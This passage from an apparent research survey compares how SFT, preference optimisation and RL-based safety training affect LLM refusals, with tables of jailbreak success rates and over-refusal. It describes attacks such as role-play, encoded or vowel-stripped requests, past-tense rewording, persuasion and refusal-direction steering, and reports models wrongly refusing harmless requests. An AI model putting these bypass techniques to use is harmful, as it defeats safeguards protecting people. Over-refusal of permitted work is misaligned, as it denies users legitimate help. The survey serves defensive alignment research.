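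The tests used 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts built from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They also included 250 harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous, to measure over-refusal. Llama Guard identified the harmful answers, and refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases.

| Model and measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
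| Llama, WildJailbreak ASR | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama, StrongREJECT ASR | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama, harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak ASR | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma, StrongREJECT ASR | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, harmless requests refused | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak ASR | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
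| Qwen, StrongREJECT ASR | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen, harmless requests refused | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest ASR on both benchmarks for all three models, although for Qwen on StrongREJECT, its lead over SFT with reasoning was too small to mean much. It also refused fewer harmless requests than ordinary SFT, so refusing more often in general cannot explain its advantage over SFT.

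The StrongREJECT prompts consisted of 60 direct requests and 60 prompts for each of six attacks. On Llama after ordinary SFT, role-play succeeded 65% of the time, instructions to open with an eager phrase 56.7%, and the other attacks about 20–30%. On Gemma after ordinary SFT, attacks that reframed the request succeeded roughly 50–60% of the time. SFT with reasoning reduced the success of such attacks to about 10–17% on Llama and at most about 20% on Gemma. ORPO blocked nearly all of them on Llama and every one on Gemma, though zero successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

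Qwen's weakness was different. All three trained versions mostly resisted role-play and persuasion, but some encoded requests still succeeded. Before training, requests with their vowels removed or their letters shifted succeeded more than 70% of the time. After ORPO, 11 of the 60 requests without vowels (18.3%) still succeeded, making up most of the roughly 16 successes across all 420 prompts. Ordinary SFT had about 31 successes in total and SFT with reasoning about 18. Even if all of these came from the 120 encoded requests, the success rates on encoded text would be only 26% and 15%. All three methods therefore made Qwen much more resistant to encoded requests.

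The data in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison is only loosely matched, though they describe it as matched. The ORPO dataset had 11,179 prompts, so it can't have included all 16,000 Alpaca examples, and it seems to have come entirely from BeaverTails. If so, ORPO trained on almost three times as many safety examples as SFT and on no general instructions. With the same batch size and number of passes through the data, ORPO also made only about 262 updates, compared with 469 for SFT. The setup also differed on Qwen, where the researchers turned on thinking mode only for SFT with reasoning.

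The extra safety data could explain much of ORPO's lead, and the lack of general data may have made the models less capable. On 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, where guessing would give 25%. Gemma also scored lower after ORPO than after SFT. ORPO looks promising, but a fairer test would also train the SFT models on the good answers to all 11,179 prompts.

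### What training changes inside the models

The same study looked for differences in how the models compute a refusal. At each layer $l$, the researchers averaged the internal activity $h$ over 256 harmful prompts and over 256 harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r^{(l)} = \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They call this vector the refusal direction. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations usually makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. For each base model, SFT and ORPO produced directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. Adding explanations to the demonstrations therefore changed the direction more than adding bad answers did. But ORPO lowered the ASR more, so a larger change in direction does not imply a larger gain in robustness.

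Nguyen and colleagues also tested which parts of each network cause refusals. They ran a harmful prompt through the model but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a harmless prompt. Write $L$ for the model's preference for a refusal token over a compliant one. The effect of the component is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

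An effect of 1 means that replacing this component alone makes the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt. An effect of 0 means no change, and a negative effect means that the component was reducing refusal.

The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. On Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after SFT and one MLP after SFT with reasoning, while ORPO's effects were spread over several MLPs. On Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three methods. After ORPO, for example, the strongest MLP had an effect of 0.48 and the strongest head 0.19. The researchers elsewhere describe attention heads as dominant in Qwen, which contradicts these measurements.

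They suggest that SFT models are vulnerable to role-play and persuasion because their refusals depend on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. Their own results give this little support. The dominant head in Llama's SFT version had an effect of −0.33, which means it suppressed refusals rather than produced them. On Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over heads and MLPs, with effects of 0.24 to 0.47. Yet reframing attacks succeeded about half the time after SFT and never after ORPO, so something these measurements missed must account for the difference.

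The refusal direction was more useful for checking whether ORPO's low ASR on Gemma came only from refusing everything suspicious. When the researchers steered that model away from refusal, it refused 20.4% of the harmless requests instead of 31.6%, while its ASR on 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Much of the over-refusal was therefore unnecessary for resisting these attacks. The same steering reduced over-refusal in Qwen's SFT version from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised its ASR from 31.2% to 39.6%. These are single runs, and repeated runs of one model can differ. Between two runs of Gemma's ORPO version, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

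Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, had more control over the data because they trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each prompt contains operations and a string of symbols to apply them to. The combination determines whether the prompt is unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the models to answer every unsafe prompt with a special empty token.

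Starting from the same instruction-tuned model, they compared SFT, DPO and unlearning. Their version of unlearning imitates the good answer while raising the loss on the bad one. All three methods made small changes to the weights, and these changes mostly affected unsafe prompts. As a result, the activity for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters. In simplified form, with only one direction involved, the new weights act on a layer's input $a$ like this:

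$$W_{\text{new}}\,a = W_{\text{old}}\,a + \alpha\,u\,(v^\top a)$$

The number $v^\top a$ measures how strongly the input resembles the unsafe prompts from training. The vector $u$ is an output direction that the old weights hardly used, and $\alpha$ is 1 after normal training.

Suppose the model refuses when the shift along $u$ exceeds 0.5. A plainly harmful request with $v^\top a = 0.8$ gets a refusal, and a harmless one with a value of 0 gets an answer. A jailbreak with a value of 0.2 also gets an answer, because the model processes it almost like a harmless request. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in successful jailbreaks. The jailbreaks produced activity close to that of safe prompts, so the weight changes from safety training had little effect on them.

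DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than SFT did. They also made the models' output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and made attacks harder to construct. Unlearning uses no preference formula, so the benefit may have come from training against bad answers, which both methods do. SFT did not use those answers, so the data differed here too.

Part of the difference may be how much each method changes the weights. DPO separated the clusters more when the researchers used a larger learning rate, so the size of the weight change matters as well as the method. They also exaggerated the SFT model's weight change by setting $\alpha$ above 1, which made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe prompts, so the change SFT makes seems to be useful but too small. In the example above, setting $\alpha$ to 3 would raise the jailbreak's shift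 to 0.6, enough for a refusal, and leave the harmless request at 0.

Models trained with DPO were still vulnerable to some jailbreaks. With the larger learning rate, jailbreaks whose symbols mixed safe and unsafe content succeeded 97.2% of the time, and those that combined a safe operation with an unsafe one succeeded 31.5% of the time. The researchers found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but for those they compared base models with Meta's finished chat models. Their evidence for a difference between SFT and DPO therefore comes only from small models with a single, fixed refusal.

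### Comparisons that include online reinforcement learning

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, an online RL method, with three preference optimization methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO). They applied each method to the same LLaMA-7B model, which had learned to follow instructions through SFT without any safety data. All four methods used the same collection of instruction and safety data, though KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs of answers. PPO also needed a reward model, which the researchers trained on the same collection and reused for best-of-16 sampling from the starting model.

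The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully when sampled with little randomness. The first test set resembles the safety training data, and the other two come from different datasets.

| Method | Similar to training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT, no safety data) | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 sampling | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
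| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

PPO and DPO generalized much better than the other methods, and DPO did slightly better than PPO on two of the three sets. Since DPO learned from a fixed dataset, this is evidence against the idea that a model must learn from answers it generates during training to refuse unfamiliar requests. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 2% or less, but those requests were ordinary ones that few models would refuse.

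Best-of-16 sampling barely helped, although Anthropic's red-teaming study had found that a similar method worked at least as well as RLHF. A reward model can only pick a refusal if one of the answers is a refusal, and low randomness makes the 16 answers very similar. With more randomness, the starting model gave harmful answers on DataAdvisor 91.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for best-of-16. If each answer had an independent 91.3% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful only 23% of the time. The actual rate was higher probably because the starting model complied almost every time with some requests and less often with others, or because the reward model sometimes missed the safe answer. PPO can overcome a low starting rate of refusals because each update makes them more common in the next round.

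ORPO did worst of the trained methods, and Janiak and colleagues suspect the SFT term in its loss is the cause. ORPO's success on the three larger base models is consistent with this, because there it was compared only with two forms of SFT. But the ranking is not reliable. In a second experiment on Qwen2, which left out PPO, KTO gave harmful answers to 15.8% of DataAdvisor's requests, DPO to 42.1% and ORPO to 59.8%. In the same experiment, the starting model scored 83.4% on DataAdvisor but only 0.4% on BeaverTails, a surprisingly low figure that may be an error.

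The methods also had different settings. PPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and the researchers adjusted its KL penalty to prevent a steep rise in wrongful refusals. More importantly, no model learned safety through SFT alone, so the experiment compares only reward-based methods and can't show how they rank against imitation. It also used plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, did compare online RL with SFT on refusals, and they tested jailbreaks. Their method, also called AlphaAlign, uses PPO with a simple reward. A prompt asks the model to assess the request's safety before answering, and to refuse with a stock phrase if the request is unsafe. One program checks the format of the response and another looks for refusal phrases in the final answer. If $V_f$ and $V_r$ are 1 when these checks succeed and 0 otherwise, the safety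 reward is

$$R = r_f V_f \pm r_a V_r$$

with a plus sign for harmful requests and a minus sign for harmless ones. The constants $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each part. A separate reward model adds points for answers to harmless requests that are better than average. Nothing scores the reasoning directly, so the model is free to find whatever reasoning leads to the right decision.

The researchers compared this with SFT on direct refusals and with SCoT, which uses SFT to teach safety reasoning. All the models had already gone through general instruction training. The table shows each model's ASRs, then the share of harmless requests it handled correctly in a set designed to test over-refusal.

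| Model and safety training | Mixed harmful prompts (WildGuardTest) | PAIR | Searched triggers | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT on refusals | 18.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT on reasoning | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT on refusals | 3.8% | 7.6% | 13.1% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT on reasoning | 11.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 76.8% |
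| Llama-3.2-3B, AlphaAlign | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on refusals | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on reasoning | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaAlign | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.1% |

AlphaAlign matched or beat both kinds of SFT on every measure, including those for harmless requests. Its advantage over SFT on direct refusals was largest on the two smaller models. On Llama, however, SFT on reasoning improved resistance to PAIR and searched triggers nearly as much as AlphaAlign did, so much of that gain probably came from reasoning before answering rather than from the reward.

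The data also differed. AlphaAlign trained on about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts plus XSTest, while the SFT baselines used larger datasets with written answers. The researchers also evaluated AlphaAlign every ten steps and kept the best version. When judging attacks, they first applied the refusal check that had served as AlphaAlign's reward, which may have favoured AlphaAlign. They describe the PAIR and trigger attacks as new benchmarks, which suggests they used a fixed set of prompts. Searching for new attacks against each trained model would be a harder test.

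AlphaAlign also trained on fresh answers, which neither SFT baseline did. OPSA resisted prefilling better than ThinkSafe, which suggests that fresh answers can help without any reward. The earlier comparison by Jia and colleagues matched RL and SFT more closely, using the same STAR-1 prompts for both, and found a smaller advantage for RL.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their method produces deeper refusals than direct-refusal training. To measure this, they follow the model's most probable answer and add up the probability that a keyword $w$ begins at each position:

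$$\sum_{k} P(w \mid x, g_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $g_{<k}$ is the answer so far. If "illegal" has a 30% chance of coming next at one position, a 40% chance at another, and no chance elsewhere, its score is 0.7. On 100 harmful requests disguised with PAIR, words such as "illegal" scored higher after AlphaAlign, while "here", a common start to a compliant answer, scored lower.

This test can't show that RL gives deeper refusals than SFT, because the researchers compared AlphaAlign with the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, not with the version they had trained on direct refusals. AlphaAlign's prompt also asks the model to assess safety at the start of its response, so words about harm will appear there. A model could use many such words and still fail to return to a refusal after a prefilled harmful opening. The study did not test whether models recover from such openings.

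AlphaAlign also applied its safety reward to a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, without any SFT, and the result was safer than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, found that RL failed on their base model without SFT first. The results may differ because AlphaAlign's prompt describes the required format and supplies a refusal phrase, so even a model without SFT will sometimes refuse and earn a reward. RL can therefore strengthen refusals that didn't begin as imitation of written examples, although here they began with instructions in the prompt.

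### Whether later training undoes refusals

Another way to keep the base model fixed is to test one model after each stage of its training. The open recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) has three stages: SFT, preference tuning with DPO, and RL with rewards that a program can verify. In the trigger attacks by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the ASR rose sharply after the DPO stage and hardly changed after RL.

This doesn't show that DPO is worse than SFT at teaching refusals, because each stage starts from the previous one and uses different data, so the method, data and amount of training all change together. Verifiable rewards usually cover tasks such as mathematics and code, and a stage that rewards only these doesn't reinforce refusals. The small change after RL suggests that this stage did little to weaken refusals, at least against triggers.

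Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of erosion more directly in *Objective Matters*. They took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and legal reasoning, using six training objectives. These included SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, DPO, ORPO and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds explicit instructions to behave badly to some training prompts, in the hope that the model will link bad behaviour to those instructions. They then tried five kinds of jailbreak on the fine-tuned models, including role-play and translation into Zulu.

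With up to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally easy to jailbreak under all the objectives. The differences grew at 200,000 tokens or more, with vulnerability rising fastest under SFT and DPO. ORPO had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in the main experiment, on mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but its accuracy on the mathematics problems was only 60.0% with ORPO, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting.

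Averages over all amounts of training give a weaker result. On mathematics, the mean ASR was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 11.5% for SFT with the KL penalty. On the other three tasks, all six objectives were within 1.6 points of each other, about the same as the margin of error. DPO and ORPO also had a data advantage because Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones, while the SFT model received no information about safety. DPO's poor results despite this help suggest that comparisons alone do not protect refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* similarly found that refusals learned through DPO largely disappeared after harmless fine-tuning.

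*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares three ways of teaching a model to reason: SFT on written reasoning, RL similar to GRPO, and distillation from a stronger model. It pairs each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned counterpart. SFT changed safety behaviour the most. The SFT model refused far more harmless requests and was worse at suppressing harmful content, even when the system message asked for safe behaviour. This favours RL as a later stage of training for adding a skill without disturbing existing refusals, but it does not show that RL is better at teaching those refusals.

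## Whether refusals survive new wording and new kinds of harm

Role-play, encoded text and triggers found by a search program are deliberate attacks, and developers can collect examples of them. Refusals can also fail after much smaller changes that need no search program, such as a different verb tense, or when a plain request concerns a kind of harm missing from the safety training. If training with rewards teaches a model what makes a request harmful, while training on demonstrations teaches it only to spot familiar phrasing, reward-trained models should do clearly better in both cases.

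### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, so a request for instructions became a question about how people once did the same thing. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. They repeated the test with questions about the future. The table shows attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4.

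| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

A single past-tense rewrite succeeded on GPT-4o 57% of the time, so the number of tries explains only part of the rise. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rate on GPT-4o after 20 tries was 65% rather than 88%.

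Most of these models had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so a reward-based stage clearly did not teach them to ignore tense. The study included no SFT-only versions of the models, so it can't show whether SFT alone would have left them worse off. Llama-3 8B did best, but the researchers gave it the safety message that Meta wrote for Llama-2-Chat and ran the others with their default settings.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was much more resistant than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to a known attack, but no more resistant to a simple change of wording. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, triggers found on Vicuna broke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47% of requests and GPT-4o on only 1%. Rewriting requests in the past tense broke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47% and GPT-4o on 65%.

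The rewrites nearly always worked for hacking and fraud, but less often for harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests for harassment and sexual content contain more telltale words. If so, the models were partly reacting to particular words, like the hypothetical model that refuses any request containing "weapon" or "steal".

### Repairing the gap with demonstrations

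The past-tense failure is a case of mismatched generalization, so broader training data should fix it. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They mixed these with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on the other 50 requests. They also counted how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics the model wrongly refused.

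| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Harmless requests refused | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% | 23 |
| 2% | 24% | 6% | 70 |
| 5% | 0% | 22% | 78 |
| 10% | 2% | 32% | 66 |
| 30% | 0% | 61% | 39 |

The last column helps to separate a model that recognizes more harm from one that merely refuses more. It takes the share of harmful requests that the model withstood and subtracts the share of harmless ones that it refused:

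$$J = (1 - \text{ASR}) - \text{FRR}$$

FRR is the false-refusal rate. The table gives $J$, also called Youden's index, in percentage points. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that refuses at random scores 0 if the attacker gets one try at each request. Here the attacker had 20 tries, which lowers every score, but the rows can still be compared.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo with the smallest share of refusals raised its $J$ by 47 points, so it became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Between the 5% and 30% mixtures, the ASR could not fall further, and the false-refusal rate rose from 22% to 61%. Llama-3 8B, with an ASR of 27% and a false-refusal rate of 19%, has a $J$ of 54, which is lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's after fine-tuning with the smallest share of refusals.

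A few hundred imitated refusals fixed a weakness that remained after RLHF, which suggests that the weakness came from gaps in the training prompts rather than from the training method. But the researchers did not try training on the same prompts with a reward, which might have worked as well or better. They also matched the harmless requests to the harmful ones by topic but not by tense, so a model that learned to refuse every question about past crimes, including a historian's, would have scored only slightly worse on this test.

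### Style, spelling and persuasion

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests rewordings other than changes of tense. It has 440 unsafe instructions covering 44 topics, plus 20 altered versions of each. Some versions use slang, misspellings or technical terms, and others add a persuasive argument, such as an appeal to authority. A fine-tuned judge model checked whether each answer gave substantial help. The table shows how often eight models gave such help, and the last column averages the results for five persuasion techniques.

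| Model | Plain | Technical terms | Misspellings | Role-play | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 49% | 35% | 35% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 31% | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22% | 32% | 30% | 18% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 35% | 45% | 36% | 43% | 71% |
| Gemma-7B (chat) | 18% | 35% | 30% | 18% | 78% |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | 48% | 33% | 54% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67% | 83% | 69% | 97% | 83% |
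| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 76% | 69% | 96% | 82% |

The first five models had reward-based training. Vicuna learned by SFT alone, and Mistral-7B-Instruct and OpenChat had little or no training aimed at safety. The rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct and OpenChat start so high that persuasion could not raise them much further, so the size of the rise is a poor basis for comparing these two with the other models.

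Vicuna and Llama-3-70B-Instruct are easier to compare because both helped with 35% of the plain requests. Their rates also stayed within three points of each other under misspellings, technical terms and persuasion. Only role-play produced a wider gap, with Vicuna helping with 54% of requests and the Llama model with 43%, though Llama-3-70B is ten times the size of Vicuna-7B. Across all eight models, role-play added 19 to 30 points for the three without reward-based safety training and at most 8 points for the other five. Developers who use RLHF have often trained against role-play specifically, so this difference may again come from what the training covered.

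The rewrites in the past-tense study changed the tense and also turned commands into questions. In SORRY-Bench, the question form alone changed GPT-4o's rate by only 2 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 1, so the past-tense study's effect probably came from the tense.

SORRY-Bench has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It also includes topics that some developers want their models to help with, such as legal advice. Differences in the "plain" column therefore partly reflect company policy.

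### How newer models compare

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and later models can do much better. In 2026, Fu and colleagues tried persuasion on five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models that had received extra safety training without rewards. It succeeded less than 10% of the time on every model, compared with 53% to 90% in SORRY-Bench. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. Some newer SFT models, such as the version of Gemma-2-9B that Nguyen and colleagues trained, still had trouble with reframed requests.

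Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested separate training stages of OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They used requests from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, another safety benchmark. The "Instruct" branch answers directly, and the "Think" branch writes a chain of thought first. The table shows how often the final answer was unsafe, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5.

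| OLMo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after SFT, DPO and RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after SFT, DPO and RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought almost all of the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The final model was safer than its SFT version only in the Think branch on SORRY-Bench. As with Tülu 3, each stage used different data, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. The later stages may also have made the models more willing to help in general, which would appear in these rates only as a loss of safety.

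The same family includes models trained with RL directly from the base model, each with a different objective. On SORRY-Bench, their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% for a model trained on following instructions to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. So RL does not produce refusals by itself, and some versions make a model less safe than its base.

### Kinds of harm missing from training

The studies of wording changed the phrasing of requests but kept the kinds of harm familiar. Testing new kinds of harm in familiar phrasing is harder, because researchers need to control which kinds of harm appear in the training data. Pang and colleagues left some kinds out of training, but they compared only two forms of SFT. Comparisons that include preference optimization or RL usually use test datasets from another source, which mix new kinds of harm with familiar ones.

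Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) ran a test of this sort in *From Threat to Tool*, which shows how much the data matter when the method stays the same. They sampled 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's preference dataset and trained two models with SimPO, a relative of DPO. They built different training sets by varying how they produced the harmful answers that the model learns to disfavour. They measured the rate of harmful answers on 217 new prompts from the same dataset and on three benchmarks from other sources. The "unfamiliar" columns give the mean rate across those three benchmarks.

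| Training data | Alpaca, familiar | Alpaca, unfamiliar | Mistral, familiar | Mistral, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO | 10.1% | 46.8% | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| The researchers' own set | 0.5% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| Alternative A | 0.5% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 49.2% |
| Alternative B | 0.5% | 16.2% | – | – |
| Alternative C | 5.1% | 40.1% | 12.9% | 20.7% |

With each of three training sets, the Alpaca model gave one harmful answer out of 217 on familiar prompts, but its rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar prompts ranged from 10.0% to 16.2%. Alternative C did far worse on Alpaca, at 40.1%, yet came close to the best set on Mistral. All of these models had the same training objective, so a gap of this size between an SFT model and a DPO model could come entirely from their training examples.

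The table also shows that the apparent size of a drop in robustness depends on how it is measured. Before SimPO, the Alpaca model had already learned from Anthropic's data through SFT, and its rate of harmful answers was 36.7 percentage points higher on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. After SimPO on the best data, the gap was only 9.6 points, so by this measure refusals generalized better. But they generalized worse as measured by the ratio of the unfamiliar rate to the familiar rate, which rose from about 5 to about 22 because the familiar rate had fallen almost to zero.

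Neither measure accounts for some test sets being harder than others. The share of each model's original harmful answers that training removed is more informative. On Alpaca, SimPO with the best data removed 95% of the harmful answers to familiar prompts and 79% of those to unfamiliar ones. On Mistral, it removed 33% and 55%. Preference optimization can therefore produce refusals that extend well beyond the source of its training prompts, although the experiment included no model given further SFT on the same data for comparison.

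Chae and colleagues also found that scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 0.2 points. Those tests contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they would not show a rise in wrongful refusals.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compared SFT with DPO and found that DPO reduced harm more. Its test set separates widely recognized harms from "local" harms, which are specific to a culture and which safety data could easily miss. But the comparison spans eight languages, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar kind of harm.

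Guard models provide better evidence that rewards can broaden the recognition of harm. In *GSPR* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to label text as safe or unsafe and to name the category of harm. They used the same training data for SFT and RL, then tested the models on datasets from outside the training domain. The SFT version did poorly on both tasks, while the two RL versions, PPO and GRPO, did about equally well. The scores penalize false alarms as well as missed harm, so the RL versions could not have outscored the SFT version by flagging everything.

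This is close to what supporters of rewards would predict, but a guard model has an easier task than a chat model. Each training example has a known label, so the reward can be correct nearly every time, as it was in the card game used by Chu and colleagues. A guard model also only has to identify a harmful request, while a chat model must refuse it despite its tendency to answer.

### Training on the written rules

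Another way to prepare a model for unfamiliar cases is to teach it the rules behind the refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used answers that explain why a request is harmful. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more ambitious method that trains a model on the text of the company's safety policies. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1. In ordinary RLHF, developers may use written policies to label or score answers, but the model never sees the policies and has to infer the rules from examples.

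Training starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. OpenAI gives it a request along with the relevant policy, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor responses. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and uses SFT to train the model on the remaining responses. The model should now recall the rule about assisting crimes and apply it to the burglary request without being shown the policy. In the RL stage, the model writes new responses, and the reward model scores them against the policy.

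Deliberative alignment trains a model with both imitation (SFT) and rewards (RL). In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) used ablation studies, which remove parts of the training, to see what each stage contributes. They concluded that supervising the reasoning through SFT gives the model a strong starting point and that RL then refines how it reasons about safety. This is consistent with imitation establishing the behaviour and rewards improving it. But the RL stage also adds a lot of computation, so its contribution may not come only from the reward.

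OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. In its main example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, finds the policy that applies and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests. Since both kinds of error fell, o1 must be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its safety training, so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

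In an outside test of two early o-series models, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* found that rewriting requests in the past tense got past refusals on 78% of requests for o1-preview and 84% for o1-mini. When the attack succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model misjudged whether the rule applied, treating the request as a question about history and answering it. Many of the answers were also vague enough to be less useful to an attacker, so the attack success rate probably overstates the harm. Another outside test, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), found that o1 was also vulnerable to some encoded requests.

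Reasoning protects a model only if its training directs that reasoning toward safety. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so Latif and colleagues tested both modes with the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points across all four model sizes. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, whose safety score on questions about deception fell from 0.90 without reasoning to 0.71 with it.

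SFT alone can also improve safety by teaching models to reason from written safety policies. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models on about 1,000 examples of such reasoning. Safety improved by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, and reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined models that learn such reasoning from a stronger teacher. It found an "alignment gap" across seven teachers and six students and traced unsafe answers to the students' base models.

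In *EOPSA*'s comparison, the STAR-1 models, which were trained with SFT, also wrongly refused harmless requests more often than the models trained with GRPO. If the defence rate stands in for $1 - \text{ASR}$, GRPO's $J$ was 5 to 14 points higher than STAR-1's on all three models. But ThinkSafe, another form of SFT, had a higher $J$ than GRPO on the two Qwen3 models, by 7 and 3 points, and a lower one on the distilled DeepSeek model, by 11. So when false refusals are counted, the choice of demonstrations can change whether imitation or rewards ranks higher.

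## Whether refusals carry over to other languages

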